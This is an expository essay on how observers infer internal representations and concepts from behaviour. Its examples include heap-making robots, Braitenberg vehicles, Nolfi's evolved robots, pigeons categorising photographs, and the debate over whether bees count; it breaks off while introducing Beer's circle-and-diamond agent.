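# Inferring internal representations from the behaviour of embodied and closed-loop agents

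## What is being inferred, and why does a body in a loop make it difficult?

An internal representation is a state inside an agent that stands in for something in the world, and that the agent uses for that reason. Someone watching an animal or a robot sees only movement that suits the surroundings, and infers from it that the agent has, for instance, a map of the room or a memory of where the food was. Students of animal behaviour have drawn such conclusions, and argued over them, for well over a century, and people who build robots and train neural networks now do the same with machines. The conclusions are often correct, but they can be entirely wrong. The errors are easiest to study in small machines, because whoever built the mechanism knows what is in it.

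### The heap-making robots

In a 1996 paper, the ethologist René te Boekhorst and the engineer Marinus Maris described a set of simple wheeled robots they had built at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of Zurich University. Each robot had a motor on either side and two infrared sensors, one at the front left and one at the front right. Each sensor sends out a signal and measures how strongly it comes back, so the reading rises as an object gets nearer. The experimenters put three or four robots into an arena strewn with Styrofoam cubes. After about twenty minutes, according to Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, the cubes stood in a few clusters or along the wall. An observer who walked in would have said that the robots were tidying up.

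The controller was a very small neural network with one rule, intended for avoiding obstacles. If the sensor on one side responded, the robot turned towards the other side; if neither responded, it drove straight. Nothing in the network corresponded to a cube, pushing or a cluster.

Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) explain in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* that the heaps result from where the sensors sit. The gap between the two sensors is wider than a cube, and each sensor covers only a limited angle. A cube off to the left reflects the left sensor's signal, and the robot turns right, as designed. A cube straight ahead falls into the gap and triggers neither sensor, so the robot pushes it along until another cube comes up on one side and triggers the sensor there. The robot then turns away, leaving the cube it was pushing next to the one it has just avoided. This change in the arena makes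 it more likely that a robot will leave a third cube there, so the heap grows without any change in the robots.

If the builder moves one sensor to the middle of the robot's front, a cube straight ahead triggers it, the robot turns away, and no heaps form, even though the program and the arena are unchanged.

Pfeifer and Scheier use the robots to illustrate what they call the frame-of-reference problem, which is that an observer's description of behaviour does not describe the mechanism that produces it. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, reports that Maja Mataric joked about this when she showed a workshop a video of her robots moving through the laboratory in a group, saying, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing."

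### Agents, states and representations

A heap-making robot is a closed-loop agent, a system whose actions change what it senses next, so its behaviour depends on both agent and environment. Researchers use the term coupled system when they treat agent, body and environment as a single system that changes over time. An internal state is anything inside the agent that can differ while its present sensory input stays the same, such as a number in memory or activity that keeps circulating through feedback connections after the stimulus has gone. A stateless controller uses no internal state, so its output depends only on the present sensor and motor values. Many authors call such controllers reactive, and Pfeifer and Scheier apply the word to the heap-makers.

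Let *s* be the sensor readings, *m* the motor commands and *w* the state of the world, including the robot's own position. A stateless controller is a function, *m* = *f*(*s*). The readings depend on the world, *s* = *g*(*w*), and the form of *g* depends on where the sensors sit on the body, how far they reach and how wide an angle they cover. The commands also change the world, so the next *w* is *h*(*w*, *m*). Moving a sensor changes *g* but not *f*, yet the heaps disappear. An observer watching the arena sees behaviour that *f*, *g* and *h* produce together, but the question about internal representations concerns only the controller.

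The loop also makes it harder to infer memory from behaviour. The robots' behaviour late in a run depends on what they did early in it, because the cubes are still where the robots left them. The positions of the cubes serve as an external record of past actions, so behaviour that depends on the past does not by itself show that an agent has kept an internal record.

An internal state is also not enough for a representation. A motor that has warmed up over an hour may respond a little differently, but its temperature doesn't stand in for anything the agent uses. Authors differ on what else is required. Pfeifer and Scheier require only covariance, a notion they take from the philosopher Robert Cummins. Biologists, for example, call a structure in a frog's visual system a motion detector because its activity rises and falls with the presence of moving things in the frog's field of vision. By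 that standard many things count as representations, including the signal from a heap-maker's left sensor, which represents whatever is near on the left. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, whom they also quote, emphasised getting from one thing to another by a different route "when the originals are not available". The definition at the head of this section requires an internal state, which rules out the bare sensor signal, and requires the agent to use that state because of what it stands in for. To have a concept, the agent must also be able to apply it to new cases and in more than one task.

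### Fixed inputs and inputs of the agent's own making

A network that sorts photographs has no effect on which photograph comes next, so whatever enables it to sort them must lie in how it turns an input into an answer. A closed-loop agent partly chooses its inputs, so it can move to a place where the problem is easier, or move in a way that prevents the problem from arising.

Stefano Nolfi's 1996 experiments, which Pfeifer and Scheier recount, compared the two cases. A Khepera, a round robot about five centimetres across, had to tell small cylinders from walls. Nolfi first recorded the readings of its six infrared sensors in front of each kind of object, at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and trained ordinary networks to label the recordings. Networks with no hidden layer (no neurons between input and output) labelled 22 per cent of the patterns correctly. Networks with four hidden neurons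 labelled 35 per cent correctly, and adding four more neurons did not help. The readings were ambiguous in most positions, because the same object produces very different readings from different angles, and a wall and a cylinder can produce similar ones.

Nolfi then used the same recordings to simulate the robot and evolved controllers for it. From a hundred random networks, he kept the twenty that spent the most time within eight centimetres of the cylinder, copied each five times with random mutations, and repeated this for a hundred generations. The evolved robots solved the task, both in simulation and when he transferred the networks to the real robot. None of them stopped in front of a cylinder. They kept moving back and forth and slightly from side to side, which kept them within a narrow range of angles and distances. That range included some positions from which the trained networks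 could not tell the objects apart, so the robots were not simply driving to a place where the objects were easy to distinguish and identifying them from there.

The comparison is uneven because the trained networks had to label every position, including those where the object was behind the robot, which has no sensors there, while the evolved robots only had to end up near the cylinder. The trained networks' scores are also below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the marking was presumably stricter than a forced choice. On average the networks without hidden neurons evolved best, but this result is hard to interpret because, as Pfeifer and Scheier concede, extra neurons lengthen the genetic code and give evolution more to search through. The experiment does show that a robot can reliably leave walls and stay with cylinders even though its network cannot distinguish them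 from most single readings. Randall Beer's simulated agent, which catches circles and avoids diamonds, also moves back and forth under an object before catching or avoiding it.

### One behaviour, many mechanisms

Philosophers call a theory underdetermined when the evidence for it fits other theories equally well. In the same way, different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A robot with a camera, a map of the blocks and a plan for gathering them could leave the same heaps as the robots from Zurich, and so could robots even simpler than those. The robots in *Clustering objects with robots that do not compute* can detect only whether an object or another robot is in their direct line of sight, not how far away it is, and they can neither store earlier inputs nor do arithmetic. They still gather objects, using controllers that the researchers evolved in simulation. They do this better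 if they can tell objects from other robots, but can manage without that ability.

A walking machine built at Cornell University is a more extreme case. It has no motor, electronics or controller, yet it walks down a shallow slope with a gait that strikes people as human. Gravity and the build of its legs produce the whole gait. Someone who saw only the gait might well postulate an internal programme for walking, as Pfeifer and Scheier remark, but the machine has no place for one.

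The best-known statement of the general point predates all of these robots and comes from Herbert Simon's "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). Simon considered an ant's path across a beach, which is irregular and hard to describe. He proposed that the ant, as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that the complexity of its path largely reflects the complexity of the beach. A rule such as "obstacle on the right, turn left" may alone produce the swerves. Pfeifer and Scheier imagine an ant a hundred times larger that follows the same rules. It would walk more or less straight, because pebbles would no longer be obstacles to it.

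Simon called his account of the ant an empirical hypothesis, though the literature often treats it as a finding. The test was whether simple properties would account for what the ant does in that environment and in similar ones. Weizenbaum (1975) took the passage as an example of science that deliberately distorts reality and then accepts the distortion as a complete account. However, Simon had limited his claim to the ant as a behaving system, and had granted that ants are complex at the level of cells and molecules. A more serious problem is that the swerves are only part of the behaviour. The ant is also heading home, and a rule for avoiding obstacles does not specify where home is. In one model of how desert ants find the nest, described by Pfeifer and Bongard, the ant stores an image of the surroundings when it leaves and steers by that image when it is back in the area. If the model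 is right, the ant's simple rules depend on an internal state that is a fairly good candidate for a representation. It can also be wrong to infer simple control from simple-looking movement. Moving a hand in a straight line looks trivial but takes more neural control than swinging it around.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg explored this problem in *Vehicles* (1984) through thought experiments about simple carts, some of which have a light sensor and a motored wheel on each side. In one cart, each sensor is connected to the wheel on the opposite side, and more light makes that wheel turn faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel more than the left, so the cart turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed. Braitenberg called this cart aggressive. In another cart, each sensor is connected to the wheel on its own side, and light slows the wheels, which turn steadily in the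 dark. A lamp on the left slows the left wheel more, so this cart also turns towards the lamp, but it stops gently nearby. Braitenberg called this behaviour love. Although the two wirings are opposite in both respects, an observer who recorded only that the carts turn towards lamps could not tell which cart had which wiring.

Braitenberg's later vehicles have richer connections, such as one that speeds up a motor as the stimulus grows to a certain point and slows it beyond that. He keeps adding parts until mental descriptions become, as Cosma Shalizi puts it in a review of the book, irresistible. Shalizi notes that all the vehicles could be built, and that some very similar ones had been around since the 1940s and 1950s. These included the British neuroscientist Grey Walter's robot turtles, Elmer and Elsie, which circled one another when lamps were mounted on top of them, in ways that reminded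 Walter of mating dances and territorial fights.

Braitenberg drew from this a law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention", which the web page *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains to mean that it is much harder to guess an internal structure from behaviour than to create a structure that gives the behaviour. Anyone who knows the wiring, the body and the surroundings can let the vehicle run and see what it does. But an observer who sees only the behaviour can always explain it by several different wirings, and is likely to choose the one that resembles his or her own way of doing the task.

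Dennett considers the robot builders' use of this law a major difference between research on autonomous robots and traditional artificial intelligence. He also observes that when a robot does not do what its builders expected, they adjust it until it does. The heap-making robots therefore prove that heaps can arise without any representation of heaps, but they do not make it probable that a beaver or a bowerbird works the same way. Dennett also criticizes the builders for underrating representation, since an agent can become much more competent by accurately representing its own activities.

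### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to get is behaviour in familiar conditions, meaning those in which the agent lives or for which it was designed, evolved or trained. This behaviour shows what the coupled system can do, but it is poor evidence about which mechanism produces it, because researchers only propose mechanisms that would produce it.

Behaviour in altered conditions separates more of them. Simon's "similar environments" are examples of such conditions, as is the ant of a hundred times the size. For the heap-making robots, one could use cubes wider than the gap between the sensors. A robot of the Zurich type should turn away from these cubes, while a robot with a plan for gathering blocks should still try to gather them. The alteration has to suit the question, though. Moving the sensor stops the heaps, but it might also make a robot with a plan fail, so that result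 alone would not exclude a plan. It is decisive in Zurich because the robots' internal rule is already known.

Measurement and intervention inside the agent examine the mechanism directly. In an intervention, the experimenter deliberately changes an internal state to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Measurement without intervention is weaker than it seems, as Marom, Meir, Braun and colleagues (2009) demonstrated in *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, using a Braitenberg vehicle that included living neurons. Their Lego robot had two ultrasonic eyes, which stimulated a culture of cortical neurons at two different sites. A program recorded the order in which eight of the neurons first fired, used that order to infer which side the nearest obstacle was on, and drove the wheels accordingly. The robot avoided every obstacle for 1,500 seconds.

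The team then imitated a physiologist who does not know the design and suspects that the overall firing rate carries the information. They ignored which neuron was which, counted the whole network's spikes in five-millisecond steps over a tenth of a second, and trained a classifier on these counts. Such a classifier is a probe, a model trained to read a property of the world from internal activity. On data not used in training, it identified which eye the stimulus came from with an accuracy of 0.9. The team suspect that most physiologists would have stopped there and announced that firing rate was the code. The firing rate does carry the information, but the program that steers the robot never uses it.

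An intervention would have exposed the mistake. Exchanging one neuron's spikes for another's changes the steering but none of the counts, while adding some late spikes changes the counts without affecting the steering. A reviewer, Ehud Ahissar, had suggested looking for an experiment in which the weaker of two models fails. Marom and colleagues accept that this might work for their robot, which has a single design principle, but argue that a nervous system that evolved to serve many functions may have no single principle, so different models would do better under different extreme conditions. That is a good reason not to expect one neural code for everything an animal does, but experimenters can still test whether a particular state affects behaviour as a representation would, provided they can reach that state and change it without changing much else.

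## What would show that an agent has a concept and does not merely sort things correctly?

Ants of many species carry dead nestmates out of the nest. In 1958 the biologist Edward O. Wilson and two colleagues traced this behaviour to oleic acid, which a decaying ant gives off. Workers carried away anything that smelled of it, including live ants that struggled after the experimenters had daubed them with it. In an ordinary nest the workers sort the dead from the living almost perfectly, but they do it by a smell that leads to one action.

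Few people would credit these ants with a concept of death. Allen and Hauser (1991), who took "concept" as a test case for applying mental terms to animals, suggested an experiment on vervet monkeys that would test for more than a fixed response. The experimenter plays a mother the recorded call of her infant after it has died and she has seen the body. If she no longer responds as she did when it was alive, what she learned from seeing the body has changed her response to the call. A fixed link between one stimulus and one action cannot produce that change.

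Philosophers often use "concept" to mean an abstract entity, but in psychology, and in essays such as *Do honeybees have concepts?*, the word usually means a mental representation. It is difficult to say what behaviour would be good evidence of such a representation.

### Criteria for a concept

Experimenters most often test for transfer. They train an animal to choose members of a class over non-members, then present new members, usually without reward so that it cannot learn during the test. Success shows that the animal has not simply memorised the training items, but it does not show which property the animal is using, because any cue shared by the old and new members could produce the same result. For example, an ant that recognises corpses by their oleic acid will also respond correctly to new corpses, because they contain it too.

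A concept should also be available for more than one purpose. Starzak and Newen develop this condition for beliefs in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. Of two people who believe the sun is shining, one may go to the beach for a tan and the other may stay home for fear of skin cancer, so nobody can predict the action from the belief alone. By contrast, knowing that an ant has detected oleic acid is enough to predict what it will do next. Starzak and Newen call a state decoupled if it is not tied to any particular action and can combine with many other states, and they think decoupling comes in degrees.

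Learning is not enough to show that an agent has a concept. The piping plover, a shorebird that nests on the ground, lures predators away from its nest by pretending to have a broken wing. It can learn that a particular person who has come near the nest and never attacked is harmless. But when it classes someone near the nest as a predator, its only response is the broken-wing display. Although experience has changed what triggers the display, the bird's representation of predators is still tied to that one response.

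The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more demanding condition, now known as the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any object *b* they can think about. A person who can think that the dog is wet and that the cat is asleep can therefore think that the cat is wet. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar property, systematicity, central to their theory of thought. Calvo, Martín and Symons, in *The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents*, give the example that anyone who understands "Carnap likes Quine" also understands "Quine likes Carnap".

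Read strictly, Evans's condition covers every combination of the thinker's concepts, so no finite series of trials can establish that it is met. Peter Carruthers defends a weaker version, in which each concept must combine with some others, and argues that honeybees satisfy it because they combine directions and distances with different kinds of goal. Calvo and colleagues look for systematicity in behaviour itself, even in a vine that reaches for a surface, tests it, withdraws and tries a slightly different position. A standard that a vine can meet is too lenient to separate concepts from competent sorting, though their approach may be a good way to study how intelligent behaviour began.

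Donald Davidson, by contrast, denied that animals have beliefs. He thought a dog could believe that a squirrel is in the tree only if it had endless further beliefs, most of them true, about squirrels and trees. Stephen Stich thought that animals might have beliefs, but that we could not say what they are without sharing most of their background beliefs. Starzak and Newen reply that flexible patterns of behaviour can justify ascribing belief-like states before anyone can specify their content. This seems right, but it gives an experimenter less to predict, because the hypothesis that a pigeon has some concept is much weaker than the hypothesis that it has a concept of people.

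Allen (1999), in *Animal Concepts Revisited*, added a criterion that experimenters can test without language. For example, it is reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of trees if it systematically tells some trees from some other things, can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and can use what it detects to do better. To detect a mistake, the animal needs some standard other than the mistaken response itself, and Allen argues that only an internal representation worth calling a concept can explain this ability. An animal that changes its choice after tasting bitter quinine does not meet the criterion on that evidence, because the experimenter has detected the error for it.

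Allen offered these conditions as good grounds for crediting an animal with a concept, not as necessary or sufficient ones. They are hard to apply. In many experiments an animal can skip a trial, and the experimenter checks whether it skips more often when the discrimination is difficult. Smith, Beran and colleagues concede in *Animal Metacognition* that simple associative learning could produce the same pattern in some of these designs. If stimuli near the boundary have brought less food, an animal can learn to avoid them without monitoring its own uncertainty. Honeybees also skip difficult choices, and the researchers who discovered this suggested that a circuit for associative learning might be enough to explain it.

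Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, combine several of these requirements. On their account, an animal with a concept of red can recognise red in different objects, can pick out other properties of the same red object, and treats red as one of a family of contrasting properties. Its response must also depend on more than the current stimulus. They place such representations between nonconceptual ones and full propositional thought, and conclude that some animals, such as grey parrots and apes, can reasonably be said to have them.

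Irene Pepperberg taught a grey parrot, Alex, to use English words. When shown an object such as a green wooden triangle, Alex could name its colour, shape or material, depending on the question, and he was right about 80 per cent of the time. Given two objects, he could say which of these properties they had in common. A link from each object to one response cannot explain his answers, because they changed with the question even when the object stayed the same. He also did well with objects that were new to him, which memorising an answer for every pair of question and object would not explain.

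### A machine that stores every answer

A system with a large enough memory could meet all these criteria. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a simple machine that stores every sensible typed conversation of a certain length, all written out by a team of people. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and it continues this way until the end. The stored conversations include answers to new questions, recombined ideas and apologies for the machine's own mistakes. The machine therefore converses as sensibly as the team, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster.

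The same argument applies to agents that move. An agent with ten on-off sensors can receive 1,024 different readings, so a stateless controller needs a table of at most 1,024 rows. If the right action depends on all the readings so far, the table needs a row for every possible sequence of readings. After a hundred steps there are 2<sup>1000</sup> sequences, which is more than 10<sup>300</sup>, compared with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the visible universe.

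Dennett and others argue that we can trust behaviour because nobody could build a lookup table that large, so anything that does well in a long and unpredictable test must use a more compact mechanism to produce its answers. Block replies that he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and that a merely possible machine is enough to refute it. Both can be right. An experimenter studying pigeons or robots, which have limited memories, can ignore the table if the test contains enough cases that the animal or the robot's designer could not have prepared for. But this rules out only wholesale memorisation, since a compact mechanism can still respond to the wrong property.

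Another reply accepts that the machine is not intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than the processes behind it. This reply has some merit, since typed conversation excludes most of what speakers do with words, such as using them to find things or to comment on the weather outside. But a defender of Block can give the machine a camera and arms, although it would then need a longer table.

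### Pigeons and photographs of people

In 1964 the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported what became the standard case of an apparent concept in an animal. They put each of five hungry pigeons in a box with a small screen and a switch to peck. In each session the bird saw about eighty colour slides from a stock of more than 1,200, and roughly half of those shown included at least one person. The people were of all ages, clothed or naked, near or far, and sometimes partly hidden. Pecking brought food from time to time when the slide contained a person, and never when it did not.

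Within about ten sessions, all five pigeons were pecking faster at the slides with people, and they kept improving for months. Because the experimenters kept changing the slides, the birds could not have relied only on memory of particular pictures. Their mistakes also looked sensible, since they sometimes missed people who were largely hidden and sometimes pecked at cars, boats or houses with nobody in sight. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that pigeons can form a complex visual concept.

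Later experiments made this conclusion less secure. Vaughan and Greene showed in 1984 that pigeons can learn an arbitrary division of 320 snapshots and remember it more than a year later, so memory can contribute far more to such tasks than people had assumed. John Cerella trained pigeons to pick out the cartoon character Charlie Brown, and they still did so when he cut the figure up and rearranged the pieces. A bird that accepts a scrambled Charlie Brown has learned some of his parts or textures, but may know nothing about how they fit together. When D'Amato and Van Sant repeated the people task with capuchin monkeys in 1988, the monkeys transferred well to new slides, but they also tended to mistake pictures with a patch of red, such as one of a slice of watermelon, for pictures of people.

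Sorting by patches of colour and sorting by people can give nearly the same results on a random collection of photographs, so more photographs of the same kind would not show which method an animal is using. The test needs pictures that the two methods would sort differently. In a more revealing test by Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber, pigeons learned to pick out pictures of people with a part of the body missing and then saw the missing part alone. The birds tended to group it with the people. Nothing in the training pictures could have taught them this, and the effect depended on whether they had seen that part on real people. This is much better evidence that the birds connected the pictures with something they already knew. However, the response was still the familiar peck, and a bird might have associated heads with bodies only because it had always seen them together.

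### Bees and numbers

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* recounts that Hans kept tapping until he noticed cues that his questioner unintentionally gave when he reached the right number, so the arithmetic took place in the coupled system of horse and questioner. Experimenters studying number in animals have since taken care to remove such cues, but displays of objects contain others that are harder to remove.

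The evidence that bees respond to number comes from several different tasks. In 1995 Lars Chittka and Karl Geiger trained honeybees to feed between the third and fourth of a row of identical tents. When they put more tents along the same route, some bees landed too early, and when they put fewer, some flew too far. In a task described in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees saw a sample display at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then had to choose the arm whose display had the same number of items, even when the shape, colour and arrangement were different. Pahl, Si and Zhang reviewed such work in *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (2013) and found that bees transferred what they had learned to new objects and numbers, though insects in general failed with quantities above four.

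Scarlett Howard and colleagues then made larger claims. In 2018 they reported that honeybees which had learned to choose the display with fewer items would also choose a blank sheet, as if it contained zero items. In an interview with Giusti (2026), *The Math Skills of Honey Bess*, the neuroscientist Mirko Zanon describes another experiment, in which bees had to add one to the number of shapes in a blue sample and subtract one if the sample was yellow. After seeing two blue shapes, for example, they had to choose three. They applied the rule to shapes and numbers they had not met in training. Bees also learned to match invented symbols to quantities. According to ScienceAlert's *Bees Actually Can Count, New Study Suggests*, they were right 75 to 80 per cent of the time in training and 60 to 65 per cent in the tests, where guessing would give 50.

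This record is impressive by the criteria of transfer and use in several tasks. What it implies about a bee's internal representations depends on how difficult the tasks are for a nervous system, which depends partly on how the bee moves.

### Counting by flying over things

A network that estimates number from a whole picture at once needs many units. One influential model, described in *Counting insects*, has 530 and can estimate up to five items. The network in Vasas and Chittka (2018), *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, needs only four units, because the simulated bee flies over the items one after another at a height of one or two centimetres and sees little more than one item at a time.

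The first neuron responds whenever the brightness beneath the bee changes, as it does at the edge of a dark shape on a white sheet. It passes its signal to two memory neurons, each of which feeds back to itself so that its activity fades gradually. One of them receives a strong signal and goes almost to its maximum at any change. The other receives a weak signal and rises a little with each change, so it accumulates a rough count. The fourth neuron, the evaluation neuron, subtracts the second memory from the first:

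evaluation = memory of recent change − accumulated count

Its activity therefore falls as the bee passes over more items. To choose two items and avoid four, the simulated bee leaves a display if the evaluation drops below about 0.8 and lands if it finishes its scan first. Given the flight path of a real bumblebee in this task, the model landed on and rejected the same displays as the bee. With other decision rules, it can choose the larger number or stop at a certain landmark. In a simulation of Howard's task, it ranked the blank sheet lowest more reliably than real bees, which had failed to choose zero over two.

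Vasas and Chittka conclude that the bees may owe their success to their flight movements and that counting does not require concepts such as "more", "less" or "zero". Their model shows that success in these tasks is not enough to infer such concepts, but it does not show that bees lack them. Nobody had recorded the flight paths in Howard's experiment, so the simulation assumed ideal ones. Vasas and Chittka also set the connections by hand. Rapp, Nawrot and Stern (2020) point this out in *Numerical Cognition Based on Precise Counting with a Single Spiking Neuron*, where they ask how a network could learn them.

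The model does have internal states. Its accumulator neuron keeps a trace of items the bee can no longer see, and the decision to land depends on that trace because it rises with the number of items. The trace is therefore a reasonable candidate for a crude representation of number. It falls short of a concept because the modellers, not the simulated bee, decide which task it will serve.

Scanning is well documented in bumblebees. In *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns*, MaBouDi, Galpayage Dona and colleagues (2020) filmed bees that had learned to tell two items from four or one from three. The bees inspected the items one by one, took longer over displays with more items, and rarely returned to an item they had already inspected (less than one per cent of cases). To avoid returning, a bee must remember where it has been, which the four-neuron model assumes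 it can do.

Movement can also make shapes easier to recognise. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues (2025) simulated the visual system of a bee that moves sideways across a pattern and views five overlapping patches in turn. Signals from earlier patches reach the next layer after longer delays, so all five arrive together. After the model was shown pictures of flowers and landscapes without any reward, neurons in that layer came to respond to bars of particular orientations moving across the view. The researchers then added a simple circuit for learning from reward and trained twenty simulated bees to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with a hundred exposures to each.

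The simulated bees did best when they scanned only the lower half or the lower left corner, from two centimetres away and at the speed of real bees. They did worse when they scanned the whole pattern, hovered in place, flew three times as fast or looked from ten centimetres away. The lower half of a plus sign has one upright bar, while the lower half of a multiplication sign has two slanting bars, so a bee that finds an upright bar there can land without scanning the whole figure. Such a bee would also pass a transfer test with larger or thinner plus signs. A better test would keep the lower half of each figure and swap the upper halves.

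Real bees seem to use the same kind of shortcut in a task that was supposed to require the concepts of above and below. Vasas and Chittka report that an analysis of flight paths suggested the bees looked only at the bottom of each pattern. If the reference object was there, the other object had to be above it.

### Number or some other quantity

A display with more items usually differs in other ways too. If the total black area stays the same, for instance, the combined length of the edges tends to increase. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, examined the displays from Howard's work on zero. Area was constant, but number had a correlation of 0.93 with edge length and 0.92 with spatial frequency, which measures how often light and dark alternate across an image. The size of the convex hull, the smallest outline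 that encloses all the items, also increased with number, though the correlation was weaker.

Researchers trained ten honeybees to choose the display with more shapes and ten to choose the one with fewer. Each display had one to four shapes. Each bee trained until it got at least eight of ten consecutive choices right, which took about 41 choices on average. With shapes they had not seen before, the bees followed the rule in 71 per cent of their choices, and a conventional study might have ended with that test.

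Two further tests separated number from the other cues. In one, all displays had two items, but some had longer edges, a larger hull and a higher spatial frequency. Bees that used number should have had no preference, but in about two-thirds of trials the tested bees chose the display that would be correct if they had learned those other quantities. In the other test, displays of two items scored higher on all three quantities than displays of three, and the bees chose the display that was incorrect by number 63 per cent of the time.

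MaBouDi and colleagues also built a network of nine neurons that learns the task from spatial frequency alone. Seven sensory neurons each respond most strongly to a different frequency, an eighth makes the decision, and the ninth signals reward or punishment. For a display with spatial frequency *s*, the decision neuron's activity is

*D*(*s*) = *F*(Σ *W*<sub>k</sub> *g*<sub>k</sub>(*s*)),

where *g*<sub>k</sub>(*s*) is the response of sensory neuron *k*, *W*<sub>k</sub> is the strength of its connection and *F* keeps the total within limits. Training adjusts the connections to increase the difference in *D* between rewarded and unrewarded displays, and the network chooses by comparing the two values. It transferred the rule to new shapes and to numbers outside the training range. It also put the blank sheet at the bottom of the scale, since a blank sheet has no edges and no alternation of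 light and dark. A preference for an empty display is therefore no special evidence of a concept of zero.

In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Howard, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026) reply that the earlier analysis left out the low spatial frequencies on which bees' vision depends. Bees see coarse patterns and miss much of the fine detail that a computer measures in the image file. When the team reanalysed the displays using the range of frequencies bees can perceive, the link between frequency and number became much less consistent. They conclude that the bees were processing true numerosity. Popular Science's *Honeybees understand basic math* quotes them as inferring "abstract numerical reasoning".

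The correction matters because an animal cannot use a cue it cannot see. The correction is also strong evidence against the nine-neuron network as a model of what the bees did, but it does not show that they reasoned abstractly. The team reanalysed displays and did not test new bees, and the new figure for spatial frequency alone does not explain why the bees in the 2021 study preferred two items to three, or three to two, when the other quantities favoured that choice. They may have used edge length or the convex hull. Bees could also be able to respond to number and still prefer another cue when one is available. MaBouDi and colleagues say their results do not show that all studies of number in animals are wrong.

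The two sides also have different processes in mind. Zanon, speaking to Giusti, calls the number sense a direct and fast estimate that needs no counting, whereas the flight paths of bumblebees suggest that they inspect items one at a time. Recordings of honeybees in Howard's tasks would help show whether they do too.

### Which criteria can behaviour alone meet?

Behaviour can establish transfer to whichever new cases the experimenter tests, and the choice of cases determines which explanations survive. Ruling out one cue at a time is not enough, because an animal that has learned several can fall back on another. MaBouDi and colleagues therefore recommend varying all the continuous cues in training and then testing them together. In an earlier experiment, they offered bumblebees ten displays at once, including pairs with the same number of items but different edge lengths. The bees followed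 the number rule and showed no preference within the pairs.

Even that result left other explanations open. Displays with more items take longer to scan, so the bees could have learned how long scanning took. *Duration discrimination in the bumblebee Bombus terrestris* reports that bumblebees can learn which of two flashing lights stays on longer. The bees could also have accumulated changes in brightness, as the four-neuron model does.

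These two accounts make opposite predictions about a bee that experimenters delay in the middle of a scan. If the bee relies on duration, it should overestimate the number of items. Vasas and Chittka expect it to underestimate, because the accumulated count in their model fades with time. They also predict that bees cannot learn to choose the middle one of three numbers, because a single threshold separates only high from low. In 2019, Maria Bortot and colleagues published evidence against this single-threshold rule. Bees that had learned to choose three items over two preferred three to four in the test, and bees that had learned to choose three over four preferred three to two. The circuit would need at least a second threshold to make these choices.

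The order of an animal's choices can be as informative as the total number correct. Bumblebees that learned to choose by relative size performed well above chance, but the sequence of their choices showed that midway through training they had switched to the simpler rule of staying with an option after a reward and changing after a failure.

It is harder to show that an animal uses the same concept in several tasks, because it may solve each task with a separate mechanism. If teaching it something new in one task immediately changes its behaviour in another, that is better evidence of a shared state than success in both. Bortot and colleagues came close to this test when they trained honeybees to choose the larger or smaller number of items. The bees then chose larger or smaller shapes accordingly, without further training. This suggests a common scale of magnitude but does not support a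 separate concept of number. To test recombination, experimenters can try pairings that the animal has never encountered, but they can test only a sample, so they cannot show that the animal meets the strict generality constraint. Evidence that an animal detects its own errors is convincing only if it corrects them before any feedback and its reward history for those stimuli does not predict the correction.

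MaBouDi and colleagues consider transfer between the senses some of the strongest behavioural evidence for number. Monkeys have matched a mixed sequence of shapes and tones to a display with the same total number of squares. Edge length cannot explain this, since a tone has no edges. A mechanism that adds a fixed amount for every event, seen or heard, could explain it, but that is not much of an alternative to representing number. If a state goes up by the same amount for each item of any kind, and the monkey uses it for that reason, the state represents number at least approximately. Whether the monkey also has a concept of number depends on what else it can do with that state.

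## How does a simple simulated agent tell circles from diamonds?

In 1996 Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve University, published experiments with a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, so it seems to recognise shapes. Beer calls this behaviour minimally cognitive, meaning that it is the simplest kind that raises interesting questions about cognition. The agent is small enough for an observer to follow every part of it from moment to moment, whereas experimenters who study bees and pigeons have to work out the mechanism from outside.

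The 1996 paper left those questions open. According to Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, it ended with the questions of whether the agent has circle and diamond detectors and whether it uses representations in any meaningful sense, or whether its network merely produces the right behaviour when coupled to that body and those surroundings. To find out, Beer analysed the best agent from the experiments in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003).

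### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the bottom of an arena. One object at a time falls towards it at 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to either side. Circles are 30 units in diameter. Diamonds have sides of 30 units and fall with a corner pointing down, so they are about 42.4 units wide.

The agent senses objects with seven distance-sensing rays spread over 30 degrees. Each ray gives no signal if nothing is within its reach, and a stronger signal the nearer the object is. The network's only information about the object is therefore these seven distances.

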